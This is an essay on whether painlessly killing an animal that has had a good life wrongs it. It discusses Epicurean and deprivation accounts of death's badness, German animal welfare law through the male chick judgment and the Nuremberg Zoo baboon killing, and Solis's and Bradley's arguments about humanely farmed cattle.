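# Whether painless killing wrongs an animal that has had a good life

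## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Whether painless killing wrongs an animal that has had a good life depends in part on a much older question, whether death is bad for the one who dies. The conventional view in Western countries is that cruelty to animals is wrong and painless killing is not. Anna Charlton and Gary Francione, who reject this view in an essay on Big Think, illustrate it with animal shelters. People are generally outraged when someone tortures a dog, but most do not object when shelters routinely kill unwanted dogs with an injection of sodium pentobarbital, so long as a trained person gives the injection and the dog does not suffer. Fuller (2022), in *How bad, if at all, is death for nonhuman animals?*, similarly observes that the average person would see nothing particularly bad in killing a happy chicken in her sleep but would be appalled if the sleeper were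 a friend.

### Bentham's defence of eating animals

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and jurist who founded modern utilitarianism, gave a classic statement of the conventional view. Utilitarianism holds that acts are right in so far as they increase happiness and reduce suffering. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham wrote that the question about animals is not whether they can reason or talk but whether they can suffer. Campaigners for animals still quote that line, but they less often quote his defence of meat-eating in the same passage: "we are the better for it, and they are never the worse."

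Bentham gave two reasons for allowing people to kill animals. Animals have no "long-protracted anticipations of future misery", and death at human hands usually is, and always could be, quicker and less painful than the death they would meet in nature. Bentham added that animals that trouble humans are "never the worse for being dead", but saw no reason to allow people to torment animals. This was Bentham's considered view. According to the dissertation *Bentham on the Moral and Legal Status of Animals*, Bentham accepted some moral obligations to animals and still defended eating them, working them and even hunting them.

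Neither reason shows that animals are "never the worse" for being killed. The first concerns dread, which a creature feels while it is alive. It helps to explain why a practice of killing people would make people miserable, but it leaves open whether a creature loses anything by dying. Charlton and Francione take Bentham to mean that animals are unaware of what they lose, but the passage mentions only future misery. The second reason compares two ways of dying and leaves out the time between them. A young steer that escapes the slaughterhouse may well die a worse death, but it may also live many years longer. Bentham's conclusion therefore depends on the claim that the dead are no worse off, which he did not argue for there. Epicurus had argued for it two thousand years earlier, and his argument applies to humans as much as to cattle.

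### Death, harm and wrong

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether death is bad for the animal, whether killing the animal harms it, and whether killing it wrongs it.

To harm someone is to make things go worse for them. When lightning kills a healthy horse, the death can be bad for the horse even though nobody has harmed it. A vet who puts down a dog in incurable agony kills it without harming it, if more life would only have been worse for the dog. Wronging someone is different from harming them, and means failing to do what you owe them. Cornell (2020), in *Competition Wrongs*, separates wronging someone from acting wrongly. Tax evasion or felling an ancient tree may be wrong without wronging anyone in particular, whereas someone who has been wronged has a complaint and may resent the act or demand an apology. An animal cannot voice a complaint, but neither can a baby, and hardly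 anyone concludes that babies cannot be wronged.

Businesses often harm their rivals without wronging them. Cornell quotes the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein's example of a manufacturer who builds a better mousetrap and takes a rival's customers. The rival is worse off, perhaps ruined, but has no grievance.

Killing may wrong someone without harming them. Suppose a person has one day left to live and wants to live it, though it will be neither pleasant nor painful. Someone who kills them that morning takes away nothing good but, on almost anyone's view, still wrongs them. *What Is Morally Wrong with Killing Animals* (Naconecy, 2018) quotes a principle from the philosopher Jonathan Glover that killing a person who wishes to stay alive is directly wrong in all but the most extreme circumstances, even where living on may do that person no good. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned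 along similar lines in 2006, when it ruled against a law that would have let the state shoot down hijacked airliners. The passengers would almost certainly have died soon anyway, but the court held that human life has the same protection however much of it remains.

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan defends a stronger claim, the Equal Wrongness Thesis, which holds that the wrongness of killing a person does not depend on how much the victim loses. Karhu rejects this in *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*. Karhu argues that killing someone a month before their natural death is as wrong as knocking them unconscious for that last month, which is as wrong as knocking them unconscious for a month in the middle of life. If all killings of persons were equally wrong, killing someone with fifty good years ahead would therefore be no worse than putting someone in a coma for a month, which is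 absurd. The argument concerns how wrong a killing is, and it still allows that the killer in the one-day case wrongs the victim, since drugging a person for a day against their will wrongs them even if the day would have been dull. McMahan limits the thesis to persons, so it does not settle how the size of the loss affects the wrongness of killing an animal.

### The idealised case

Philosophers test whether killing itself wrongs an animal by imagining a case in which nothing else could wrong it. In this case, the animal has had a good life, it feels no fear beforehand and no pain at the end, and no companion, human or animal, grieves for it. It would also have gone on living well had it not been killed, unless a particular version of the case differs. Naconecy's example is a free-range pig that someone shoots once in the head while it sleeps.

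Real slaughter is far from this idealised case. Many farmed animals do not have good lives, and transport, rough handling and failed stunning can all cause fear or pain. Charlton and Francione consider humane treatment a fantasy as a standard, because animals are property and people generally protect animals' interests only as far as it is profitable. If they are right, then even if killing in the idealised case wrongs no one, that would excuse very little of the meat people eat. But this is an objection to suffering, which Bentham also opposed, and the dispute over painless killing sets suffering aside.

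### Well-being, moral status and persons

Well-being is how well an individual's life goes for that individual. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain count towards it, while others add things like getting what one wants. Well-being rises and falls over time, and lifetime well-being combines the good and bad of a whole life.

An individual has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. If the only reason not to injure a cow is that it belongs to a neighbour, it has no moral status. For a utilitarian, having moral status means that the individual's well-being counts towards total well-being. Other theorists add that we have duties to the individual and wrong it if we breach them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, many of these theorists recognise a highest grade, full moral status, which brings a very strong presumption against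 killing, even if the killing does no harm. On their view, we may not kill a being with full moral status even to save several others.

The reason to save a human before a rabbit might be stronger only because the human would lose more by dying, in which case the two could still have equal moral status. But on the common-sense view, newborn babies and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status, while most animals do not. The encyclopedia's survey suggests that no existing theory fully justifies drawing the line there.

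A person, in the sense philosophers use here, is an individual that is self-conscious and to some degree rational and autonomous. A newborn baby is not yet a person in this sense, and some nonhuman animals may be. Some writers use "moral person" differently, to mean anything with full moral status. Being a person in the psychological sense does not settle what others owe to that individual.

### Epicurus and Lucretius

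Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, written around 300 BC, told his reader that death and the living never meet: while we exist death has not arrived, and "when death is come, we are not". The letter is brief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) fills in the missing premises. In slightly shortened form the argument runs:

1. Only pleasant experiences are good in themselves for anyone, and only painful ones are bad in themselves.
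2. Death is not an experience, so it is not bad in itself for the one who dies.
3. Something can be bad for someone indirectly only if it causes them to have something that is bad in itself.
4. The dead do not exist, so death causes them no experiences, and it is not bad for them indirectly either.
5. Nothing is bad for anyone except in itself or indirectly.
6. So death is not bad for the one who dies.

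The Epicurean argument does not show that painful dying is harmless, since dying can hurt. It is therefore strongest in the idealised case, where dying is painless. But no step in the argument mentions species, intelligence or foresight, so it applies to humans too, and anyone who uses it to defend eating beef will find it much harder to condemn murder.

Some consequences of the Epicurean view are hard to believe. The philosopher Simon Cushing points out that it makes attempted murder worse for the victim than successful murder. He adds that this does not refute the Epicurean if nobody can find a faulty step in the argument, which seems fair.

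In *De Rerum Natura*, a Latin poem of the first century BC, Lucretius compares the time after death to the time before birth. People not yet born felt nothing during the wars with Carthage, when everyone alive feared for who would rule. He argues that we will likewise feel nothing after death, and concludes that we have no more reason to dread that time than to regret the ages before we were born.

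### Replies to the Epicureans

Most critics attack the third step. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel replied in 1970 that something can be bad for a person because of what it prevents, even if they never feel the loss. For example, an anaesthetic is good for a patient before surgery because it prevents pain, even if it brings no pleasure. The same drug is bad for someone who receives it just before a joyful occasion, even though they sleep through the event and never suffer from missing it.

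If losses count, we can measure what an individual loses by dying by comparing the life it had with the life it would otherwise have had. This comparison doesn't require the individual to be human or to have any level of well-being after death. In the encyclopedia's example, Hilda dies painlessly at 25 and would otherwise have had 25 flourishing years followed by five bad ones. Her lifetime well-being is lower than it would have been, and in that sense her death is bad for her. If most of those years would have been miserable, the same death would have been good for her.

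An Epicurean can ask when Hilda is worse off, since she is missing nothing before she dies and does not exist afterwards. Philosophers have defended nearly every possible answer, including "at no time". That answer fits the comparison best, because the difference between two lifetime totals has no date, just as the fact that six is less than seven has none. The Epicurean may insist that nothing is bad for someone unless it leaves them worse off at some time, but that is close to assuming what is in dispute. Another worry is that, by this comparison, too many things count as harms. Most lives would go better with a winning lottery ticket, yet lacking one hardly seems a harm. Nagel suggested excluding possibilities that are too remote, which would not exclude the ordinary future of a healthy animal.

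The usual reply to Lucretius is that birth and death differ in the way that matters, because birth starts a good thing and death stops it. Some defenders of Lucretius argue instead that people are inconsistent, since they want to die later but do not wish they had been born earlier, though either would lengthen their lives. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, answered that humans care more about future goods than past ones. Others answer that people have projects directed at the future. These answers concern human attitudes, and a cow probably has no attitude to the time before its birth. For the cow, the only question is whether a life can be worse for ending early, which we can answer directly by comparing the lives it could have had.

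### What an Epicurean can still hold against killing

Epicureans can still object to killing because it bereaves relatives, frightens the public or damages the killer's character. The idealised case removes the first objection and leaves little of the other two, and none of the three is that killing wrongs the victim.

Burkhardt (2019), in *Epicureanism and the Wrongness of Killing*, argues that we have a reason not to kill even if the Epicureans are right that death is harmless. If we knew that death harms its victims, their interest in avoiding harm would give us a reason not to kill them. Nobody has conclusive proof that death is harmless, so we already have some reason of that kind. Burkhardt compares a blindfolded man swinging a bat at a birthday party, who cannot tell whether a friend is within reach. Her interest in not being hit gives him a reason not to swing, even if she is in fact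 at the far end of the yard. Burkhardt writes about killing people, but the reasoning also applies to any animal whose death might be a loss to it. The strength of the reason is unknown, and a confident Epicurean could judge it weak.

The other option is to say that killing wrongs its victim without harming it, as in the one-day case. An Epicurean who says this but wants to protect only people, and not pigs, has to explain why we owe people something we do not owe pigs, and Epicurus's argument about death does not help explain that.

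### The rival accounts

On the deprivation account, death is bad for its victim to the extent that it takes away further life that would have been good. On desire-based accounts, how bad death is depends on what the victim wants, and in some versions death is bad only for a victim with a desire that gives it a reason to stay alive. McMahan's time-relative interest account also counts the good life lost, but gives it less weight when memory, desire, intention and character link the victim only weakly to that future. The replaceability argument, which Peter Singer made prominent, is that creating another individual at least as happy can compensate for killing a happy one. On animal rights theories, at least some animals have their own claim against being killed, which benefits to others do not ordinarily override.

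## Male chicks and zoo baboons: German law on killing without good reason

Most laws on killing animals are close to Bentham's view. They regulate how an animal dies but do not require a good reason for killing it. In the European Union, Regulation 1099/2009 requires people who kill farmed animals to stun them first by an approved method, with an exception for religious slaughter. For chicks up to 72 hours old, the approved methods include maceration, in which a machine shreds them almost instantly. In the United States, the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 requires slaughterhouses to make cattle, pigs, sheep and other livestock insensible to pain before hoisting or cutting them. It also exempts religious slaughter, and the Department of Agriculture does not apply it to poultry, which are the great majority of the land animals Americans eat.

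A farmer who shot a contented pig cleanly in its sleep would break neither law. In Germany the farmer would also need a reason, but selling the pork would be enough.

### What counts as a reasonable ground

Under Section 1 of Germany's Animal Welfare Act, the law's purpose is to protect the "life and well-being" of animals, as fellow creatures for which humans are responsible. It continues: "No one may inflict pain, suffering or harm on an animal without reasonable ground." Under Section 17, anyone who "kills a vertebrate without reasonable ground" faces up to three years in prison or a fine, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026). Cruelty is a separate offence in the same section, so a killing can be criminal even if the animal felt nothing.

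The leading interpretation of these words comes from *The killing of male chicks will only remain permissible for a transitional period* (2019), a judgment about hatcheries by the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for disputes with public authorities. The court held that killing a chick harms it within the meaning of section 1, because the Act protects an animal's life as well as its well-being. Germany's previous animal protection law, from 1933, did not do this, and neither do the laws of most other EU countries. The only comparable law the parties could point to was Austria's.

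German law therefore rejects the Epicurean view. The judges relied on the wording of the Act and on the government's explanation of it when it was a bill, and did not argue that a day-old chick loses something by dying. They also left open whether the killer wrongs the chick.

How far the Act protects animals depends on what counts as a reasonable ground, which is why Hager calls this its central concept in *The reasonable reason in the German animal protection statute* (2016). Lawyers have read it in two ways. The hatchery in the 2019 case argued that a ground is reasonable if it is sound, understandable and serves a legitimate interest, and that courts should not weigh that interest against the animal's interests. On this reading, the Act would forbid killing out of sadism or on a whim but allow almost any killing that made business sense. The court chose the stricter reading, which requires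 the human interest to outweigh the animal's in the particular circumstances.

### Day-old chicks

Since the 1960s, chicken breeders have developed some breeds to lay many eggs and others to put on meat quickly. Males of the egg-laying breeds don't lay eggs and grow too little meat, too slowly, so hatcheries used to kill them shortly after they hatched, usually by gassing or maceration. German hatcheries killed about 45 million in 2012. The hatchery in the court case killed about 200,000 a year and found takers for roughly as many live ones.

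In 2013 public prosecutors in Münster concluded that killing male chicks was a crime, but they dropped their case against one operator because he could not have known this. The state government then had local authorities forbid the practice. The hatchery challenged the order against it and won in two lower courts. The German text of the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's judgment, *Untersagung des Tötens männlicher Küken* (2019), summarises the second court's reasoning. The lower court's judges accepted that the chicks suffered the greatest possible harm to their physical integrity, but they gave the hatchery's interests more weight. They reasoned that people breed, keep and kill farm animals for the market, and that rearing these males made no economic sense.

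The Federal Administrative Court rejected this reasoning in June 2019. It accepted that saving money is a legitimate interest and that the constitution protects the freedom to run a hatchery, but held that an interest is not a reasonable ground simply because it makes economic sense. Animal protection has been an aim of the state under the German constitution since 2002, and the judges took this to mean that they should give animals more weight than people did in 1972, when parliament passed the Act. The fact that foreign hatcheries could keep killing chicks and undercut German ones did not change their view. They concluded that the practice denied the life of a male chick "any value in its own right".

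The hatchery won anyway. Tests that reveal a chick's sex inside the egg were close to commercial use, and an immediate ban would have forced hatcheries to start rearing millions of cockerels and then convert again soon afterwards. The court held that avoiding this double conversion was itself a reasonable ground for continuing the killing temporarily. It could not declare the killing unlawful and allow time to adjust, because killing without a reasonable ground is a crime and the judges saw no basis for tolerating a crime during a transition.

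This is awkward if the law is meant to protect each chick's life. A chick that hatched in 2019 had as much to lose as one that hatched later, and the cost of converting a hatchery twice is still an economic cost. The Tierschutzverein für Berlin, an animal welfare society, responded with the headline *Geld zählt mehr als Tierleben* (2019), or "Money counts for more than animals' lives". That is a little unfair, since the court had ruled that money could not justify the practice permanently, though it did accept money as a justification for tens of millions more deaths.

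In 2021, parliament passed a law banning the killing of day-old chicks from January 2022 onward. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2021) discuss the bill alongside the judgment. Hatcheries can rear the males for meat, switch to breeds that produce both eggs and meat tolerably well, or test the eggs and destroy the male ones before they hatch.

The law also limits how late hatcheries can destroy an egg. The original plan was to forbid destroying eggs after the sixth day of the 21-day incubation, starting in 2024. In 2023, after research for the agriculture ministry found no sign that embryos feel pain before the thirteenth day, parliament relaxed the limit so that the ban applies from that day.

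Pain is an odd basis for the cut-off in a law that protects life as well as well-being. If a hatchery could destroy an egg painlessly on day fourteen, the embryo would lose no more future than it would have on day ten. The best defence of the cut-off is probably that an embryo that cannot feel anything is not yet a subject with a life to lose, so destroying it deprives nobody. On that view, the switch to egg-testing prevents harm by ensuring that there is no chick, rather than by giving male chicks the lives that the court thought hatcheries were treating as worthless.

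### The Nuremberg baboons

The chicks were killed too young to have had a good life, but the Guinea baboons at Nuremberg Zoo were a settled group in which animals had lived and bred for decades. The zoo killed twelve healthy baboons from the group on 29 July 2025.

The zoo, Tiergarten Nürnberg, justified the killing by a lack of space. It said the group numbered 43, in an enclosure built for 25 baboons, plus their young according to Güttel's *Hunderte Anzeigen* (2026). The zoo had kept the species since 1942 and belonged to a European breeding programme that maintains reserve populations of threatened animals. In earlier years it had sent surplus baboons to zoos in France, China and Spain, but it could no longer find takers. The broadcaster DW reported that contraception had not worked as the zoo had hoped, and that the zoo fed the bodies to its predators. Stadt Nürnberg, the city that owns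 the zoo, described the killing in *Tiergarten verkleinert Paviangruppe durch Tötung* (2025) as a last step after years of looking for alternatives, taken in consultation with the veterinary and environmental authorities.

Shrinking the group by preventing all births would also have had drawbacks. The day before the killing, Tiergarten Nürnberg (2025) published a paper that described the baboons' layered society and cited the European zoo association's recommendation to keep at least 20 together. The zoo therefore wanted a group large enough to live normally and go on breeding but small enough for the enclosure.

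Opponents replied that the zoo had caused the overcrowding itself. The Stewardship Report quotes the campaign group Pro Wildlife, which called the killing "avoidable and illegal" and blamed irresponsible breeding. It also cites Christoph Maisack, head of an association of animal protection lawyers, who argues that letting animals breed without control does not give a zoo a reason to kill healthy ones. Before the killing, six organisations had appealed to the city council's environmental committee to stop it. According to Wild beim Wild's *Stop the plan to kill baboons in Nuremberg!* (2025), part of their complaint was that the zoo wanted to make room for further breeding.

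Protesters chained themselves to the enclosure and staff received death threats. A year later, Knauth (2026) reported in *Nürnberger Tiergarten* that prosecutors had received nearly 800 criminal complaints and were still investigating. No decision on charges had become public by late 2026. The zoo's director, Dag Encke, had said he hoped for a ruling on the principle.

A precedent counts against the zoo. In 2010 a court convicted the director and three employees of Magdeburg Zoo for killing three newborn tiger cubs, whose father had turned out not to be a purebred Siberian tiger. A higher court upheld the convictions. Some vets objected that the courts were criminalizing people who had to manage surplus animals, and argued that the veterinary profession should have more say in what counts as a reasonable ground.

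Lawyers who write about surplus laboratory animals mostly take the stricter view. Casper and Gerritsen (2024), in *Die Tötung überzähliger Tiere*, raise serious legal and ethical doubts about routinely killing mice, rats and fish that do not fit an experiment. A later article, *Die Tötung überzähliger Tiere in der tierexperimentellen Forschung* (2025), argues that lack of space or money cannot in principle be a reasonable ground. If that is right, it weakens the zoo's case, but the zoo can cite more than its own convenience. Moritz, Zehrer and colleagues (2025), in *Populationsmanagement in zoologischen Einrichtungen*, list conservation, research, education and recreation as the purposes of zoos (one of the four works at Nuremberg Zoo). On the court's weighing test, these purposes count in the zoo's favour, as does the welfare of the baboons that remained in the enclosure.

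The chick judgment does not clearly decide the case. The zoo did not breed the baboons knowing that it would kill them at once, and it had found homes for surplus animals before. But a zoo that keeps breeding when nobody will take its animals can foresee a surplus. The zoo also killed the twelve for the sake of the other baboons and the breeding programme, not for their own good.

### Why killing for meat is allowed

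Knauth lists the usual reasonable grounds for killing an animal as slaughter, hunting, fishing, disease control and ending the animal's suffering. Only the last is for the animal's benefit. Slaughter kills hundreds of millions of animals in Germany every year.

The Act contains rules on how to slaughter animals, so parliament cannot have meant to forbid slaughter. In explaining the original bill, the government also made clear that protecting animals' lives was not meant to rule out every justified killing for human purposes. This explains why the courts allow slaughter, but it does not show that meat is a better reason for killing than the hatcheries had.

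The Federal Administrative Court distinguished killing male chicks from slaughter in two ways. A hatchery kills the chicks as early as possible, having known from the start that it had no use for them, and it does so to avoid a cost, whereas people use slaughtered animals to meet a human need. Neither difference makes the death much better for the animal. Farms typically slaughter meat chickens at about six weeks, while a healthy chicken can live for several years, so a meat chicken gets a few more weeks than a male chick (often not good ones) and still loses nearly all the life it could have had. An animal also gains nothing from being eaten. If day-old chicks became a delicacy, hatcheries could say they were killing them to meet a human need, but each chick would lose just as much.

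The reaction to the baboons gives some support to the view that the law really protects people's feelings about waste. In *Befragung in Deutschland* (2025), a survey of 2,008 adults commissioned by the animal rights organisation PETA, 69 per cent thought the killing wrong or rather wrong and 15 per cent thought it right or rather right. Most Germans eat meat, so many of those who objected presumably accept the killing of healthy pigs. But the survey question described twelve healthy baboons killed for lack of space and left out the failed attempts to rehome them. The results also don't show whether people objected because they dislike waste, feel sympathy for monkeys or believe the zoo should have planned better.

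Other features of the law fit this explanation badly. Killing a healthy dog without a reasonable ground is an offence even if the killer owns the dog and nobody ever finds out. The court also objected to the killing of male chicks even though rearing them would have used far more feed and money, so the test is not waste either. It appealed to "current ethical values", but it drew these from parliament's changes to the Act and the constitution rather than from opinion polls.

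German law is better described as giving an animal's life some weight of its own while exempting certain customary uses of animals from the weighing. The court came close to admitting this when it observed that even in ordinary slaughter nobody balances the animal's interest in living against the owner's interest in using it. Some lawyers want to narrow the exceptions. Before the chick judgment, state animal welfare commissioners (Tierschutzbeauftragte der Länder) pointed out that a Frankfurt court had ruled as early as 1984 that economic reasons alone are not enough. Felde (2024), who co-wrote a standard commentary on the Act, made the same point to parliament when it was considering a reform. But a rule against purely economic reasons would not obviously affect slaughter, because defenders of slaughter can always say that its purpose is food. A farmer who rears male chicks for a few months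 and then sells them for meat complies with the Act, and no one has to show that the meat is worth more than the years the birds would have had.

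## A healthy cow killed on a humane farm: what death takes from her

The German judges held that killing a chick harms it, but they based this on the wording of a statute and did not have to explain what the chick loses. On the deprivation account, it loses whatever good life it would otherwise have had. The account is easiest to test on an adult animal that has had a good life. An example would be a healthy three-year-old cow who has always lived on good pasture with a settled herd, and whose farmer kills her instantly, before she notices anything.

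### Bradley's argument

The philosopher Ben Bradley, in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, applies the account to cattle in a short argument:

1. A death is bad for the one who dies exactly when it leaves their lifetime well-being lower than it would have been had they lived on.
2. Some cows' deaths leave their lifetime well-being lower in this way.
3. So some cows' deaths are bad for them.

The first premise is the deprivation account. The second needs only modest assumptions: pleasure is good for a cow and pain is bad, cows feel both, and some cows would have more pleasure than pain if they went on living. Other things may be good or bad for a cow too. The premise also doesn't require cows to be clever. Bradley mentions a newspaper report that cows bear grudges, make friends and get excited by intellectual challenges, but he is willing to grant his opponents that cows' mental lives are much poorer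 than this.

Bradley sets aside the Epicurean view because it would make death harmless to people as well. He also sets aside David Benatar's pessimistic view that no human life is worth living. He argues against philosophers who think death is usually bad for people but not for cows. Some reject the first premise and hold that death is bad only for a victim with the right kind of desire. David Velleman rejects the second because he thinks a cow has no lifetime well-being for death to reduce.

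Velleman thinks that how well a person's life goes depends partly on how its episodes fit together. Suppose a couple could either work through their difficulties and live happily, or divorce and live just as happily with new partners. Velleman thinks the first life is better because the effort they put into the marriage pays off. A cow cannot think about her life as a whole, and Velleman holds that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that cannot care about it. He concludes that a cow has good and bad moments, but that they do not add up to a good or bad life.

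Bradley replies by imagining two futures for a cow. In one, someone tortures her constantly until she dies, and in the other she is happy and free. If a cow's moments do not add up to anything, neither future is better for her than the other, which is very hard to believe. Bradley suggests that Velleman has confused two ways in which a whole can be valuable. The happiness of a school class is good because each pupil's happiness is good, even though the class itself cannot care about anything. A cow's life can likewise be good because her days are good. If she cannot contemplate her life, she misses at most the further value of a life story, such as overcoming an early misfortune.

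This reply seems right, though it leaves a difference between cows and people. Someone who dies halfway through writing a book may lose more than the pleasant days they would have had, because their earlier work is wasted. A cow probably loses only the pleasant days, though there can be many of them.

Bradley does not conclude that eating hamburgers is wrong. His argument is compatible with cows having no moral status, in which case their deaths would be bad for them but would not matter morally.

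### How much life slaughter takes

Farmers kill most animals young because an animal that has reached full size costs money to feed and puts on little more meat. McMahan writes in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death* that beef cattle can live for 30 to 35 years but usually die at about three. He says that pigs can live for about 15 years but farmers kill them at about six months, and that chickens can live for about eight years but farmers kill them before they are a year old.

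His figure for the lifespan of cattle looks too high. *Framework for integrating animal welfare into life cycle sustainability assessment* (Scherer, Tomasik and colleagues, 2017) puts the maximum at 20 years. *Assessment of Longevity and Lifetime Productivity of Local Cattle Breeds* (Sawicka-Zugaj, Chabuz and colleagues, 2025) also says that cattle can live for around 20 years under natural conditions. Good data are scarce because hardly anybody keeps cattle until they die of old age. *Life Expectancy of Cattle*, by the campaign group Four Paws, relies mostly on animals in sanctuaries, some of which have reached at least 20, and mentions an Irish cow, Big Bertha, that lived past 48. A cow might therefore live to 30, but 20 is a safer figure for a long life.

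| Animal | Usual age at slaughter | Natural lifespan | Share of lifespan lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef cattle | about 1½ to 3 years | about 20 years | 8–15% |
| Pigs | about 6 months | about 15 years | about 3% |
| Meat chickens | about 6 to 9 weeks | 5 to 10 years | 1–4% |

Scherer and colleagues calculated the lower age for cattle and the higher age for chickens by averaging a small number of farming systems, so both figures are rough. Some cattle die far younger. British records in *Demographics of cattle movements in the United Kingdom* show a cluster of calves slaughtered at about a week old, most noticeably in dairy herds. A dairy bull calf fetches almost nothing, and some farmers have such calves killed rather than pay to rear them, much as hatcheries did with male chicks.

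How long a cow would have lived if nobody had slaughtered her depends heavily on who would have looked after her, not just on her natural lifespan. Scherer and colleagues point out that buffalo, wild relatives of domestic cattle, can live for 20 to 23 years but on average survive for only about four to six.

Suppose that a farmer kills a steer at three, and that the steer would otherwise have lived to 20 with good care. If each year would have given him one unit of well-being, he loses 17 units. If his last two years would have been painful, at minus one unit each, he loses 13. With McMahan's figure for lifespan and no bad years, he loses between 27 and 32. The units are invented, but they show how the loss depends on the length and quality of the life he would have had.

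Ben Bramble argues in *Does the meat industry harm animals?*, on Oxford University Press's blog, that death can deprive an animal of kinds of pleasure she has not had before. His dog Gertie spends a day at the park chasing sticks, meeting new dogs and exploring places she has never been. Had she died in her sleep the night before, she would have missed these new pleasures, and Bramble thinks that is enough to make her death bad for her, whether or not she had any desires about the future. He thinks cows may also find new pleasures as their friendships develop, the seasons change the field and their calves grow up. If they do, their summers of grazing are less alike than they might seem, which weakens one objection to giving every year the same value. Some of this is speculation about cows, but the deprivation account does not need it, because a year that brings nothing new can still be pleasant.

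### What would otherwise have happened to Annie

The steer loses 17 units only if he would otherwise have lived to 20, and on a working farm he almost certainly would not have. In *How Much Does Slaughter Harm Humanely Raised Animals?*, Solis uses this fact to raise a serious problem for the deprivation account. Solis imagines a cow named Annie, who lived pleasantly on a typical humane farm until she was slaughtered this morning. To find out what she lost, we compare what happened with the nearest possible world in which she went on living, the one that differs from the actual world only as much as her survival requires.

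Even if Annie had not died this morning, she probably would not have had a peaceful old age. Her owners have neither the money nor the desire to keep her for many more years, and there are few sanctuaries for farm animals. Slaughterhouses often have delays, so the most likely alternative is that the machinery would have broken down and she would have died soon afterwards. She might also have escaped at the last second, but a domesticated cow is unlikely to fare well in the wild.

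To compare these possibilities with invented numbers, suppose Annie is three and would have the same prospects as the steer if a sanctuary took her in. A week's delay would give her about a fiftieth of a good year, and an escape would lead to a short, hard life that is worse than no further life.

| What happens if nobody kills Annie today | Chance | Further well-being | Chance × well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
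| Slaughter a week later | 90% | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Escape, hardship and an early death | 8% | −0.5 | −0.04 |
| Sanctuary until she is 20 | 2% | 17 | 0.34 |
| Average | | | about 0.32 |

On average, Annie loses about 0.32 units, or roughly four months of good life rather than 17 years. Almost all of this loss comes from the small chance of a sanctuary. If that chance is one in a thousand, and the probability taken from it is added to the week's delay, her average loss falls just below zero and the slaughter benefits her slightly. A strict version of the test would use only the nearest possible world instead of an average. If her slaughter is delayed by a week in that world, she loses a week.

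This result may answer one objection to humane farming, but Solis finds it implausible that slaughter could matter so little. Solis suggests that minor changes to the deprivation account might avoid the conclusion.

### The killer's own plans

One obvious way to change the account is to treat the killer's own plans differently. In the table, Annie has so little to lose mainly because the people who killed her today would otherwise have killed her next week.

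Suppose a man poisons his aunt on Monday for her money, having resolved to try again on Tuesday if the poison doesn't work. If his resolve counts as part of her prospects, he has taken only one day from her, and he does less harm the more determined he is and the more backup plans he makes. Nobody would accept this as a defence. The same objection applies to Annie's farmer in so far as he relies on his own readiness to kill her later.

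Comparing death today with death next week is still useful for deciding when to kill Annie. If a farmer has already decided to slaughter her and wants to know whether Monday or Tuesday would be better for her, only a day of her life is at stake. But that comparison doesn't show how much she loses if he kills her at three instead of not killing her at all. When he makes that decision, his plan to kill her next week is not a fixed fact about her prospects, because he can abandon it. By contrast, if a heart defect were going to kill her within the week, she would lose very little by dying today, whoever caused her death.

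The slaughterhouse worker has a better excuse than the farmer. If he refuses to kill Annie, a colleague may do it a minute later, and he cannot control that. He can truthfully say that refusing would not have saved her. But his colleague could say the same about him, and if both excuses worked, neither of them would have harmed her even though she is dead. It makes more sense to ask what they take from her together, by comparing her death with what would have happened if no one involved had been willing to kill her.

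Even this does not restore the full 17 units. If the farmer doesn't kill Annie but stops feeding her or turns her loose, she may be worse off than if he had killed her. We get 17 only if we compare her death with a life in which he, or someone else, goes on caring for her.

Perhaps the farmer owes Annie that care, since he bred her to depend on him. A parent could not defend killing a child by saying that they would otherwise have abandoned it. But on this approach we have to settle what the farmer owes Annie before we can measure her loss, so we cannot use the size of that loss to show that he owes her anything. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to show that killing her is wrong by showing that it harms her.

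The problem does not arise if a neighbour with a spare field would have taken her, because her realistic alternative was then a long and pleasant life. It also does not arise in the idealised case, where the animal would have gone on living well. Solis's argument is a much bigger problem for critics of actual humane farms, where most of the animals have nowhere else to go.

### Whether slaughter can be humane

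The usual definitions of humane slaughter leave out the animal's loss of future life. The RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, requires that the animal die instantly or remain insensible until it is dead, without pain, suffering or distress. The animal scientist Temple Grandin thinks slaughter done well can be a form of euthanasia. Browning and Veit (2020), in *Is Humane Slaughter Possible?*, argue that no improvement in technique could make slaughter truly humane.

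One argument against painless slaughter starts from what its proponents call the welfare position, on which people may use animals as long as they look after the animals' welfare. It does not appeal to a right to life. Its proponents argue that welfare covers a whole lifetime and includes pleasure as well as freedom from suffering, so cutting a good life short lowers an animal's welfare by removing pleasures it would have had. They count a practice as humane only if it does no more than minimal harm to welfare, and they conclude that slaughter fails this test even if the animal feels nothing.

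The conclusion follows partly from how Browning and Veit define "humane". A vet who uses the word only for methods of killing could agree with them about everything that happens to the cow. But their argument is harder to reject for the many farmers and welfare scientists who already say that good welfare includes pleasure. If a good farm must give a pig opportunities to play and root about, it is odd to say that ending all those opportunities at six months doesn't affect its welfare. Browning and Veit also argue that suffering at the end of life is especially bad, because no later pleasure can make up for it. This is a strong objection to most real slaughter, but it doesn't apply to a painless shot.

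They also consider animals on the worst farms, which may have only misery ahead of them. They accept that death might seem to benefit a crippled chicken in a crowded barn, but reply that its future is bleak because of the barn, not because of an incurable condition. Rescued animals often do well in sanctuaries, so a good life was possible.

If we measure deaths against the good lives that animals could have had, Annie's loss is again 17 units. But this standard seems too generous. If nobody will take the chicken out of the barn, killing it tonight prevents more pain than pleasure, even if sanctuaries exist elsewhere. It would be better to say that the farm harms the chicken by keeping it in such conditions and that an early death reduces the harm. Browning and Veit suggest that the real duty may be not to bring such animals into existence.

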